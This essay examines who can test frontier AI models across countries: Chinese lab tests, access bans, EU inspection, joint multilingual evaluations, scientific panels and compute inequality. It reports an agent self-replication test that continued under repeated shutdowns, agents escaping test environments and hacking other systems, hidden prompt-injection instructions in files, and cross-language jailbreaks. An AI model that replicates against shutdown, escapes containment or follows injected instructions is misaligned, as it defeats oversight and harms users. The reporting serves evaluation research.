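The laboratory's own tests are more independent, but some are hard to interpret. In the 2025 test of self-replication, an AI agent had to keep an online service running under heavy load and could start extra copies of itself to do so. Liu and colleagues report a second version in which an automatic process kept shutting down the copies. Both versions measured how often the agent started more than three copies.

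| Model | Heavy load | Repeated shutdowns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-72B (Alibaba) | 100% of trials | 0% |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 60% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 0% | 90% |

The first version made Alibaba's model look reckless and Anthropic's look careful, and the second version reversed this. Each model had only about ten trials, so neither result is strong evidence about which country builds safer AI.

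The test could not measure true self-replication in the closed models. Shanghai's testers define self-replication as an agent copying its weights, code and surrounding software to other machines. But the weights of Claude Sonnet 4 stayed on Anthropic's side, and the agent could only copy a small program that sent requests to them. Limited access also affected Liu and colleagues' test of agents that rewrite their own instructions. They left out the best closed models, citing "practical constraints". The 2025 testers also lacked a private American test of virology skills, so foreign testers may lack good test questions as well as access to models.

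China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) disputes the wider conclusion that China and the West now share an idea of AI safety, arguing that the two still differ fundamentally. This is fair, because one laboratory does not speak for the Chinese government, whose first AI rules dealt mainly with controlling information online. But the objection is about which harms a government cares about, and it does not cast doubt on the laboratory's measurements. A better reason for caution is that China has much less experience of such testing than Britain or the United States, as AI Frontiers points out.

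### Rules by country and by owner

American developers decide for themselves which foreigners may use their models. OpenAI publishes a list of supported countries and may suspend accounts used elsewhere. China was not on the list in June 2024, when the company said it would start blocking traffic from unsupported countries on 9 July, according to Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024).

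Anthropic went further in September 2025, barring any company more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions, wherever that company operates. It did this because Chinese companies were using subsidiaries abroad to get around its existing ban on use in China. Daily Tribune's *AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) quotes a commentator who called this the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major American AI company.

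Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that governments such as China's can legally force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) adds that Anthropic feared foreign subsidiaries would help put its technology to military use. Developers also worry about distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of a better one. This lets a competitor copy some of a closed model's abilities without seeing its weights.

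None of these reasons implies that Chinese engineers are incompetent or that their claims are false. The reasons resemble the other argument for exclusion that Merton described, that outsiders are enemies, and here the danger isn't obviously a pretext. The rule also depends more on who owns the company than on the user's nationality, so a Chinese citizen at a French bank may use Claude, while a French citizen at a Chinese-owned carmaker in France may not.

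The reasons for refusing access are much stronger for some kinds of access than for others. A helpful-only model would help a hostile intelligence service with cyberattacks without refusing, so no American company could sensibly lend one to a state laboratory in Shanghai. Refusing that laboratory the public version protects very little, because a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account in another country.

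Distillation is a better reason to restrict the public version, but testing a model usually takes far fewer answers than copying it. The laboratory's four tests of hazardous biological knowledge contain 2,680 questions in total. A developer could give a named foreign institute an account capped at around that number and monitor how the institute used it.

The bans have not stopped Chinese testing altogether. Liu and colleagues published scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released several weeks after it tightened its rules. Anthropic may have agreed to the testing, or the testers may have found a way round the rules. If they got round the rules, they were relying on an account that Anthropic could close at any time, which is a poor basis for checking the company's safety claims.

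### Mythos and the models that few can test

Some models are not generally available even in friendly countries. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but, citing a leap in its hacking ability, offered it only to selected organisations that would use it to secure their own software. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Some of the benefit reaches China too, because a repaired web browser is safer for everyone who updates it.

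A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also making a safety claim, one that makes its product sound impressive. By May, according to Singer, Mythos and GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. A reader in Beijing could study Anthropic's account of Mythos but could not repeat the tests behind it.

Chinese analysts still took the claim seriously. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes a May essay by the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and respected foreign policy think tank, that cited Mythos as an example of how quickly AI was advancing. So people in a rival country believed an American company's account of a model they could not examine. They may have been right to, but a warning is easier to believe than a reassurance because wrongly ignoring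 a warning is so dangerous.

In June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, which is sensible protection against misuse but complicates testing. A tester with an ordinary account who asks for help with an exploit may be measuring the weaker model, and a low score would then be very little evidence of what Fable 5 can do.

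### Proposals to restrict open weights

The asymmetry between the countries could shrink if Chinese models become harder to obtain. Quartz (2026) reported in July that the US government was considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, and that Chinese authorities were discussing curbs on foreign access to China's most capable ones. The Chinese curbs would be a considerable reversal, since Xi Jinping had just told a conference in Shanghai that China was the leading advocate of open-source AI.

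The American proposal could allow testing if it exempts researchers who download a model to study it. Even then, fewer engineers would work with these models every day and notice when they misbehave.

The Chinese proposal would do more damage to outside checks, because foreign testers rely on published weights. Curbs would affect only future models, since nobody can recall weights already downloaded. But foreign testers care most about the newest models. Z.ai has also worked with Concordia AI on the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

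A respectable argument for the curbs is that if the next GLM can break into hospital computer systems, publishing its weights would give that ability to criminals as well as testers, and the release could not be undone. A government that accepts this could require developers to keep such models closed but give foreign testers access to them. Neither the US nor the Chinese government seems to have proposed that.

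### Inspection by law in Europe

Testers in most countries have to ask a developer for access, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to require it. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), the EU's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, appoint independent experts, and request a model's source code. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in Europe and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

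By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of the two companies as soon as this month. Some lawyers think the Act does not cover the companies' tests because it exempts research. There is no sign yet that the Commission has tested a frontier model itself.

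The Act applies to any provider that sells in Europe, whether it comes from California or Hangzhou. That is close to Merton's idea of an impersonal rule, and it gives the Commission leverage that the Chinese government lacks. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) explains that China also requires developers to register and test their models. But Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their models there, so they have avoided Chinese inspection, and regulators have no sales to threaten.

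The Commission's leverage is similarly limited. It can demand a lot from a company that wants European customers, but it has much less power over a model that the company uses only in its San Francisco offices, and leading developers often have not released their strongest models.

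## Joint tests and scientific panels of many countries

The European Commission can demand access to a frontier model, but few governments can. Nine countries and the EU have linked their AI institutes in a network, whose members run tests together and compare results. Larger groups of governments have asked two panels of scientists to read the published research on AI and explain what it shows. China is not in the network, and the US government has withdrawn its support from one panel and voted against the other.

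### Ten members without China

The network's founding document is the Seoul Statement of May 2024. Germany and Italy signed it, but according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), they were not among the first ten members, while Kenya was. The other nine are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Experts from the ten members first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

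The members first called their group the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a new focus on the science of measurement. The new name describes the joint tests better, since the institutes have mostly studied how to measure models and have said little about which ones are safe.

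The network is not neutral, despite its technical name. The American agency NIST wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", terms on which China would have trouble joining.

When the network started, China had no obvious institute to send. It gained one in February 2025, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls China's self-described counterpart to the foreign institutes. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* notes that until then China's part in the network's meetings and joint tests had been uncertain. The network still had the same ten members in July 2026.

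Li and Li (2024) argued in *Can't leave China out of AI*, an opinion piece for China Daily, that Beijing belongs in any discussion of global norms because it does so much to advance AI. The joint tests suggest a more scientific reason for including China, since testers from different countries kept finding things the others had missed.

### One model, three scores

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint exercise in October and November 2024. Each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, on public benchmarks. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the results for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The Americans measured 96.4 per cent, the British 94.8 and the Singaporeans 89.9. The American and Singaporean results differed even though both teams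 had shown the model the same eight worked examples.

The teams exchanged code and logs and read the model's answers together. Their programs had used different methods to extract the final answer from the model's text, and had cut the text off at different lengths. After the teams fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

The original gap of 6.5 points was nearly as large as the one CAISI later found between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 on a leading programming test. If the two teams had belonged to rival governments and published only their scores, each might have suspected the other of cheating. They found the cause of the gap because they shared the details of their work, as Merton's norm of communism requires.

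On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes some unanswerable questions, the Americans got 82.7, the Singaporeans 77.5 and the British 73.3. This time the scores differed because the American team had told the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining its instructions, not because anyone had made a mistake. If the Americans had worked alone, they would have reported 82.7 with a margin of 0.3, and readers would not have known that another competent team could get a score nine points lower. Afterwards the institutes discussed registering their methods before a test, which would make their criteria "preestablished" in Merton's sense.

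### Ten languages

The United States did not take part in the second exercise, which Singapore led with the other eight members. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and gave them to two open-weight models, Mistral Large from France and Google's Gemma 2. The prompts were in ten languages and covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. A third AI model graded the answers, and then people at the institutes graded them.

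The human graders found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Safeguards usually worked a little better in English. They were weakest against jailbreaks, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. On privacy, however, English did worse than other languages, trailing the best one by 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

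The Korean institute compared jailbreak attempts in Korean and English and found 127 in which the model's answers really differed. Of these, 98 worked only in Korean and 29 only in English. A team testing in just one of the languages would have missed the attacks that worked only in the other.

The automated grader's reliability also depended on the language:

| Language | Answers on which the automated grader and people disagreed |
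| --- | --- |
| English, Cantonese, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

The automated grader's most common mistake was to pass an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. In response to a prompt about running a DNA test on a lock of a named person's hair, the model explained the sample requirements and recommended legal advice. The automated grader passed this answer, but the human grader failed it. A team that checked the automated grader only in English would have thought it fairly reliable, and might then have trusted it in Japanese.

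Four Korean reviewers also often disagreed with each other, and sometimes one changed their mind on a second reading. Some of the disagreement in the table may therefore come from the human graders, especially since most languages had only a few.

The Canadian institute handled Cantonese. It translated the prompts into the Hong Kong dialect but judged the answers by the laws and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt involved the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had expired in Canada in 2016, so the prompt no longer tested whether the model would help someone break the law. A grader in a country where the poem was still under copyright could have failed the same answer without either grader being biased. The exercise covered two Chinese languages, but nobody from a Chinese institute helped decide which answers were acceptable in them.

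Vij and colleagues do not reveal which model got which score. This spares the developers, and perhaps France, some embarrassment, since France took part in the exercise and one of the two models comes from there. But the prompts and both models' weights are public, so a laboratory in Shanghai could repeat most of the exercise without being a member.

Members also had unequal roles. Kenya's institute graded the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them, but it did not choose the models or define the measures. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) calls this "extractive collaboration". The phrase is harsh but seems accurate for that exercise. In the next exercise, Kenya wrote ten of the tasks.

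### Agents in nine languages

Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that the same nine members then tested AI agents. For each language, the agents got 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of private information, with simulated tools such as email and file readers. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful. In others, the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money.

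One agent passed 46 per cent of its tasks on average and the other 23 per cent, far below the scores in the chat exercise. These low rates overstate the danger, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or being unable to use its tools, and translation errors broke some of the tools. Seah and colleagues treat the rates as rough indications.

The exercise used two automated graders. Depending on the language, one gave a different grade from the human graders on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. They were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the human graders. A tester who relied on them would have rated agents less safe in Mandarin than people did, and safer in most other languages. This bias would have been unintentional, as it was when the rock under Nevada led to inflated estimates of Soviet bombs. The people who graded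 the Mandarin answers may simply have been more forgiving, which a second human team could check.

Britain, the EU and Australia tested two open-weight models on a separate set of 119 hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each puzzle. They varied one setting at a time, such as the model's instructions or its tools, and found that most changes made little difference. The choice of benchmark mattered most. On the easier benchmark, each model solved about half of the puzzles on some attempts but not others, so results from a single attempt at each puzzle would have depended partly on luck. Sharing the work made it cheaper, though one well-funded institute could have found all this by itself. The testers used American code for the harder benchmark, even though the United States did not take part.

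In July 2026 the network's members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance on best practice. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers topics including how to choose benchmarks, keep logs and get the best performance out of a model. The Canadian institute also published an argument for sharing as much as possible about evaluations while withholding dangerous details, such as test questions on biological weapons. The joint exercises had largely avoided the problem of what to withhold by using public questions. Britain and the United States have since tested Kimi K3 together, but as close allies they can share secrets that the network's ten members might not share with one another.

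### How the International AI Safety Report handles governments

The International AI Safety Report summarises research that others have done, whereas a joint test produces new measurements. Governments called for the report at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England, and Britain commissioned the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the British AI institute will provide the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home.

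The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set the rules for the first report. The chair chooses the writers and has the final say on scope and wording. Each participating country nominates one adviser, who reads and comments on the drafts. If the advisers cannot agree, the chair decides, so a government cannot remove a finding it disputes. Advisers who still object can have their view recorded in a footnote or an appendix.

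Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) kept this division in the second edition, which allocates advisory seats by country but not writing positions. The writers had "full discretion" over the content. The report lists 33 lead, chapter and other writers, of whom nine worked at American universities and one at a Chinese organisation, Concordia AI. Two professors from Tsinghua University were among the senior advisers.

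Governments have chosen both academics and officials to advise the *International AI Safety Report*. The UK government's July 2025 list of advisers includes Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, for China. The United States nominated Abby Warren, a lawyer at the Commerce Department, and several other countries also sent officials.

Thirty countries, including China and the United States, nominated advisers for the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. The 2026 edition lists the same countries except the United States. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, said that the US government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. The government has not explained why.

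The report lost little expertise when the American government withdrew, since American academics still helped write it and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI still reviewed it. Backing the report also commits a government to very little, because a disclaimer states that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. But American officials who dislike a finding can now say that their government had no part in it.

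### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms and publish an annual report. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that there were more than 2,600 candidates and that members serve in a personal capacity. Secretary-General António Guterres chose the 40 names and called the group "geographically diverse and gender-balanced".

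The UN General Assembly often makes appointments like those to its 40-member scientific panel on AI without a vote, but the United States asked for one. The UN record for February 2026 shows that 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. AP (2026) reported that the United States objected strongly. According to Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*, the United States considered the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, while Ukraine worried about the Russian nominee's ties to state institutions.

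Ukraine's objection is compatible with Merton's rule if it really concerns the Russian member's government ties, because working for a government, unlike being Russian, can be evidence about a person's independence. But an impersonal rule would have to apply to everyone, and Leila Minkara of the UN's Washington information centre writes that the panel draws some members from governments. A country that objected only to the Russian member would need to show that this member's ties were closer than those of the others drawn from governments.

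The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists a country beside each member's name, which can mislead because members do not represent their countries. Hoda Heidari, for example, is listed under Iran but has taught at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, and Iranian officials may not regard her as their representative.

Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel and presented the report in July. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. One finding was that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lag behind. The co-chairs refused to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence.

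Tanner and colleagues also describe a private discussion later that month, where participants saw the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report converging on risks such as biological weapons and lost jobs. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Bengio leads one group and co-leads the other, and both summarise much the same research. An error in that research could appear in both reports.

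The panel presented its report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The meeting was open to all 193 UN member states, as well as companies, academics and campaigners. The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments most wanted help building their own AI capacity, while most other groups put safety first. A senior adviser from the White House science office spoke for the United States about AI adoption and economic growth. The EU asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline.

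Some participants in the later discussion thought the Geneva talks had given poorer countries their first real chance to influence AI governance, while others found the talks abstract. The dialogue is due to meet again in New York in May 2027. The General Assembly has not yet provided for a third session.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China is also building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025 and Xi Jinping promoted at a summit of Pacific countries later that year. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to establish it, and its headquarters will probably be there. Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to develop AI together and narrow the gap between rich and poor.

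Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined, and thought the organisation was more a show than a set of clear commitments. They may be right, but they spoke anonymously at an American think tank's event, only days after the signing. So far there is no sign that the organisation will test models or review evidence.

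Another Chinese proposal is closer to joint testing. At a UN technology summit in Geneva that July, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, invited organisations everywhere to pool their evaluation skills and benchmarks. If enough accept, the world may have one testing network without China and another without the United States. The two networks would probably get different scores for the same model, as the first three institutes did, and would need a way to compare code to find out why.

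### Should countries have seats?

Giving out seats by country looks like a clear case of particularism. A seat reserved for one country goes to the best person available there, who may know less than several people another country had no room to send. When a government makes the choice, it may also prefer someone who will defend its policies. An official who sits on a scientific panel to protect a national industry puts country ahead of science, as Merton feared scientists would do in wartime.

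The danger is greater if countries can vote on the findings. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed an advisory council that could change the wording of the UN panel's reports by a two-thirds vote, to encourage "political buy-in". If the council's members answered to governments, readers could not tell whether a sentence was in the report because the evidence supported it or because governments had bargained over it. Two-thirds of governments may well agree on how much risk to accept, but their agreement is not evidence about whether a model can help make a pathogen.

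Supporters of national seats can reply that competence in this field partly depends on where people come from. The Korean institute knew how Korean users phrase things, and the Canadian one knew Canadian copyright law. Harding's argument about assumptions that a whole group shares also applies. These reasons justify looking for people with varied languages and legal backgrounds, though not necessarily one from each state. Choosing partly by region also need not have lowered the standard of the UN panel much, because there were about 65 candidates for every place and Guterres could probably have filled it several times over with capable people.

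They also argue that a government is more likely to believe a report if one of its own advisers took part. Few ministers can check a long scientific report themselves, so they ask someone they trust whether it is sound, and an adviser who has read the drafts and had the chance to object can tell them. Without a Chinese adviser, officials in Beijing could easily dismiss the International AI Safety Report as a document commissioned by Britain, directed by a Canadian and written mostly by Western researchers.

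It is hard to say how much seats help, and no one seems to have compared how governments with and without them use such reports. Participants in the July discussion noted that the report's division of risks into misuse, malfunction and systemic risks now appears in Chinese AI law. China has had an adviser from the start, which fits the argument that seats help. But California's AI safety law also draws on the report, though California has no seat, and the United States withdrew its support despite having one.

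The two sides are partly talking about different decisions. Under Merton's rule on claims, nationality must not affect what a panel concludes. The International AI Safety Report follows this rule fairly well, because its national advisers can criticise the text but not control it. It also prints dissents, so readers can examine the reasons for an objection whichever country it came from. The drawback is that much depends on the chair, and a government that distrusts Bengio can only record its objection in a footnote. Geography influences who writes the UN panel's report, which is in tension with Merton's rule on careers, but the General Assembly voted on the list of members and not on their findings.

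A government has less need of an adviser on a panel when its own scientists can repeat the work. Singapore's mathematics score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 because the teams found a fault in the software, which any competent group with the code and the model could have found. Most governments have neither the scientists nor the computers to do this.

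## Countries without the computing power to build or test frontier models

Merton wanted scientific work open to anyone competent, but a good computer scientist in Accra or La Paz has little chance of working on a frontier model without emigrating. Most countries have no company that builds such models and no institute that tests them. Building one costs more than most governments can afford. Testing one costs far less, so a lack of chips explains less of these countries' exclusion from testing than of their exclusion from building.

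### Where the computing power is

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025), an Oxford study, examines how much AI computing power each country has on its territory, whose companies own the data centres and whose companies supply the chips. It counts the cloud regions (clusters of large, linked data centres) of nine leading cloud companies. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, 132 of the 225 regions had AI chips. These 132 regions were in 33 countries, nine of which had only chips suited to running finished models. Of the 33, Brazil was the only country in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa.

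The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* breaks down the same regions by owner, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate where the computing power itself has gone.

| | United States | China | Europe | Everywhere else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI cloud regions on its territory | 26 | 22 | 27 (EU only) | 57 |
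| AI cloud regions its companies run | 87 | 39 | 6 | Not counted |
| Share of AI computing power since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | In the next column | About 18%, with Europe |

The first row makes AI look fairly spread out, but it shows only which kinds of chip a place has and not how many, as OECD's *The geography of AI compute* explains. The United States has a fifth of the regions but nearly three-quarters of the computing power. The second row is also limited, because the Oxford team looked only at American, Chinese and European companies and so could not have found an Indian or Brazilian one.

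Computing power is becoming more concentrated, even as cloud companies open in new places. S&P Global's *Hyperscalers continue global data center expansion despite geopolitical tensions* (2026) reports that six large providers increased their cloud regions by 7 per cent in 2025, with Mexico and Indonesia gaining two each. But the American share of new capacity rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's total computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

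Developers in the United States and China have used nearly all the computing power that has gone into training frontier models, according to a chart by the commentator Dror Poleg. Nobody seems to have counted auditors by country, but the best-known outside testing groups are near the developers or in a few rich cities. METR and FAR.AI are in California, Apollo Research is in London and Concordia AI is in Beijing. The ten-member network of government institutes has one African member, Kenya, and none from Latin America.

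### What a serious test costs

ORF Middle East (2026) puts the cost of a hyperscale data centre, the kind that can train advanced models, at hundreds of millions of dollars to more than a billion.

By comparison, a national institute that wants to test an open-weight model with a trillion parameters might run it on sixteen H200 chips continuously for four weeks, or 10,752 chip-hours. At $4 per chip-hour, that would cost about $43,000. Five testers working for three months, at $10,000 a month each, would cost another $150,000. These prices are assumptions, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor for testing to cost as much as building. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip, so the institute would need roughly a millionth of it.

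Some tests cost much more. Shanghai AI Laboratory needed 8,913 people for its persuasion test, and paying each just $5 would cost about $45,000. A test of whether a model helps people do dangerous biology needs biologists, and preferably a laboratory. The institute also has to repeat the tests when the next model appears.

Staff are probably the hardest to get, because an engineer who can run these tests well can earn several times $10,000 a month in California. Chips are easier to get, since the institute can rent them in another country, and the short delay when data crosses an ocean hardly matters in a test. The institute needs no chips to test a closed model, but it does need the developer's permission, which money can't guarantee.

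### Visas

Researchers also need permission to travel. In 2018 and 2019 Canada refused visas to many African researchers who planned to attend NeurIPS and its Black in AI workshop. In June 2025 President Trump barred or restricted entry for citizens of nineteen countries, ten of them African, and he added more countries that December.

These visa refusals break Merton's rule on careers more plainly than a shortage of chips does, because an official turns away a particular person for reasons unrelated to competence. Visa officers often doubt that an applicant will go home, and they judge this partly by the applicant's income and country. Some applicants probably do intend to stay, but this method also keeps people who would go home from attending the conference.

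Conference organisers can choose where to meet, although they cannot issue visas. The International Conference on Learning Representations met in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2023, which made the trip much easier for African researchers. NeurIPS has three sites this year, so someone refused a visa by one country can at least try another, but all three are expensive to reach from Lagos.

Watching talks online only partly replaces meeting other researchers in person. Testers probably need personal contact as much as other researchers do, since published reports leave out much of the practical detail needed to get a test to work.

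### How advantage accumulates

In a passing remark in his 1942 essay, Merton wrote that a laissez-faire democracy may permit "the accumulation of differential advantages" for some groups, even when those advantages do not reflect demonstrated differences in ability. He recalled in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988) that the idea then went unused for almost a quarter of a century.

Merton returned to the subject in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968). When a famous scientist and an unknown one write a paper together, or make the same discovery separately, the famous one tends to get most of the credit. Merton named the effect after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who have and taking away from those who have not. Much of his evidence came from Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, and he later admitted that she should have been listed as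 a co-author.

The paper also applies the principle to the concentration of resources and talent. Credit brings grants, equipment and good students, which help a scientist do work that earns more credit. Merton cites Zuckerman's finding that 49 per cent of future American laureates working in universities did their prize-winning research at five universities that employed less than 3 per cent of the country's university teachers. Those five kept 70 per cent of the future laureates they had trained, compared with 28 per cent of their other PhDs.

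The five universities may simply have been good at spotting talent, so such figures do not prove that advantage leads to further advantage. A 2018 study by Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt, which FORRT's *Matthew effect (in science)* lists among its references, comes closer to proof. It compared young researchers in the Netherlands who had narrowly won an early grant with others who had narrowly missed it. The two groups had nearly the same review scores, but the winners collected more than twice as much funding over the next eight years, partly because those who missed out applied less often afterwards.

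In AI, the process starts most obviously with computing power. A company with many chips trains a better model, which attracts customers and investors, whose money buys more chips. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic. A company in Kenya would start much further behind.

A developer can use data from its customers to learn how people phrase requests and where its model goes wrong, and then improve the model. If the model is poor at Yoruba, Yoruba speakers will use it less or write to it in English, so the developer will learn less about its mistakes in Yoruba.

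Talented people then move to where the chips and colleagues are. When a Ghanaian engineer leaves for London, the university in Accra loses a teacher, and its next good student has one more reason to leave. Reputation matters for auditors too. A developer about to release a model has little time and will probably call the group that tested its last one. A new group in Nairobi has no record of such tests because nobody has let it do one.

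Merton thought this process had limits. He suggested that a department can hold only so many stars before younger scholars who feel overshadowed want to leave, that a poorer university can beat a rich one by concentrating on a few fields, and that democratic governments may deliberately spread funding more widely. AI shows some signs of such limits. Fudan University's summary of Stanford's 2026 index reports a notable decline in America's ability to attract AI talent. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 but gets comparable results on several benchmarks.

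Concentrating on a few fields looks like the most promising approach for countries that want to test models. An institute in Nairobi could become the best in the world at testing for fraud in East African languages, even though it will not overtake UK AISI at everything.

### Would more testers find more?

Supporters of wider participation often combine an argument about justice with one about knowledge, which is that excluded testers would find failures that others miss.

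This is hard to test directly, because nobody can list the failures that testers would have found if someone had hired them. Merton ran into the same difficulty with gifted children who develop late. People know about the ones who eventually succeeded, but not about the ones schools gave up on.

The indirect evidence is fairly good. In the multilingual joint tests, many attacks that failed in English worked in Korean. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to 79 per cent of the requests in at least one of these languages, and to under 1 per cent in English.

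But Yong and colleagues worked at Brown University in the United States and used Google Translate. Once they had thought of testing Zulu, they could do it without speaking the language. A developer in San Francisco could test every language that Google Translate covers in the same way, or hire Zulu speakers.

I think the case for local testers is stronger where a tester has to judge what would do harm.

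A Kenyan who has lived with mobile-money fraud knows which fake messages would fool a neighbour. A test written in California and then translated may never check whether a model will write them. Companies can hire people with this knowledge, but an employee may not be free to publish a result that embarrasses the company.

The argument does not require an institute in every country, because the first Swahili-speaking team will probably find more new failures than the tenth.

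### Who decides whether a risk is acceptable

The argument about justice is that people who bear a risk should have a say in judging it, even if they would find nothing new. In March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini, in the Marshall Islands. The yield was about two and a half times what its designers expected, and fallout reached people living on Rongelap and other atolls. Better physics could have corrected the estimate, but it would not have given the islanders a say in whether to take the risk.

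If criminals can use an American or Chinese model to break into a Ghanaian hospital's computers, people in Ghana have a strong claim to take part in deciding how much danger is worth accepting, because it is their hospital. They have no special authority over the estimate of how likely an attack is, which should depend on evidence under Merton's rule on claims.

A dangerous model may threaten everyone, and no developer can consult eight billion people. That is a good reason not to give each person a veto, but a weaker reason to leave the decision to one company and its own government, since other governments can speak for their citizens, however imperfectly.

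Wider participation would not necessarily make AI development more cautious. At the Geneva dialogue in July, governments mostly wanted help building their own AI capacity. People who support participation only to slow AI down may not like what the new participants ask for.

Having a say is also worth little to people who cannot tell whether a developer's claims are true. The argument about justice is therefore a reason to have local testers even if they discover nothing.

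### Are unequal resources discrimination?

Sceptics can reply that nobody is discriminating against Ghana. They can argue that chips are expensive, that Ghana has less money than California, and that a journal fully satisfies universalism by judging Ghanaian papers fairly.

They are right that a journal's rule against considering nationality does not oblige reviewers to provide authors with computing power. Much of the inequality in computing power also reflects real achievement, since Nvidia's engineers earned their lead by designing better chips.

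But Merton did not think fair judgement was always enough. After the remark on differential advantages, he wrote that government may be needed "to maintain universalistic standards", because unearned advantages can unintentionally close off careers. Being born near Nvidia's offices, for example, is an unearned advantage, even for an engineer who earned a job there. A talented student at a university without computers has no chance to show that talent or contribute to science.

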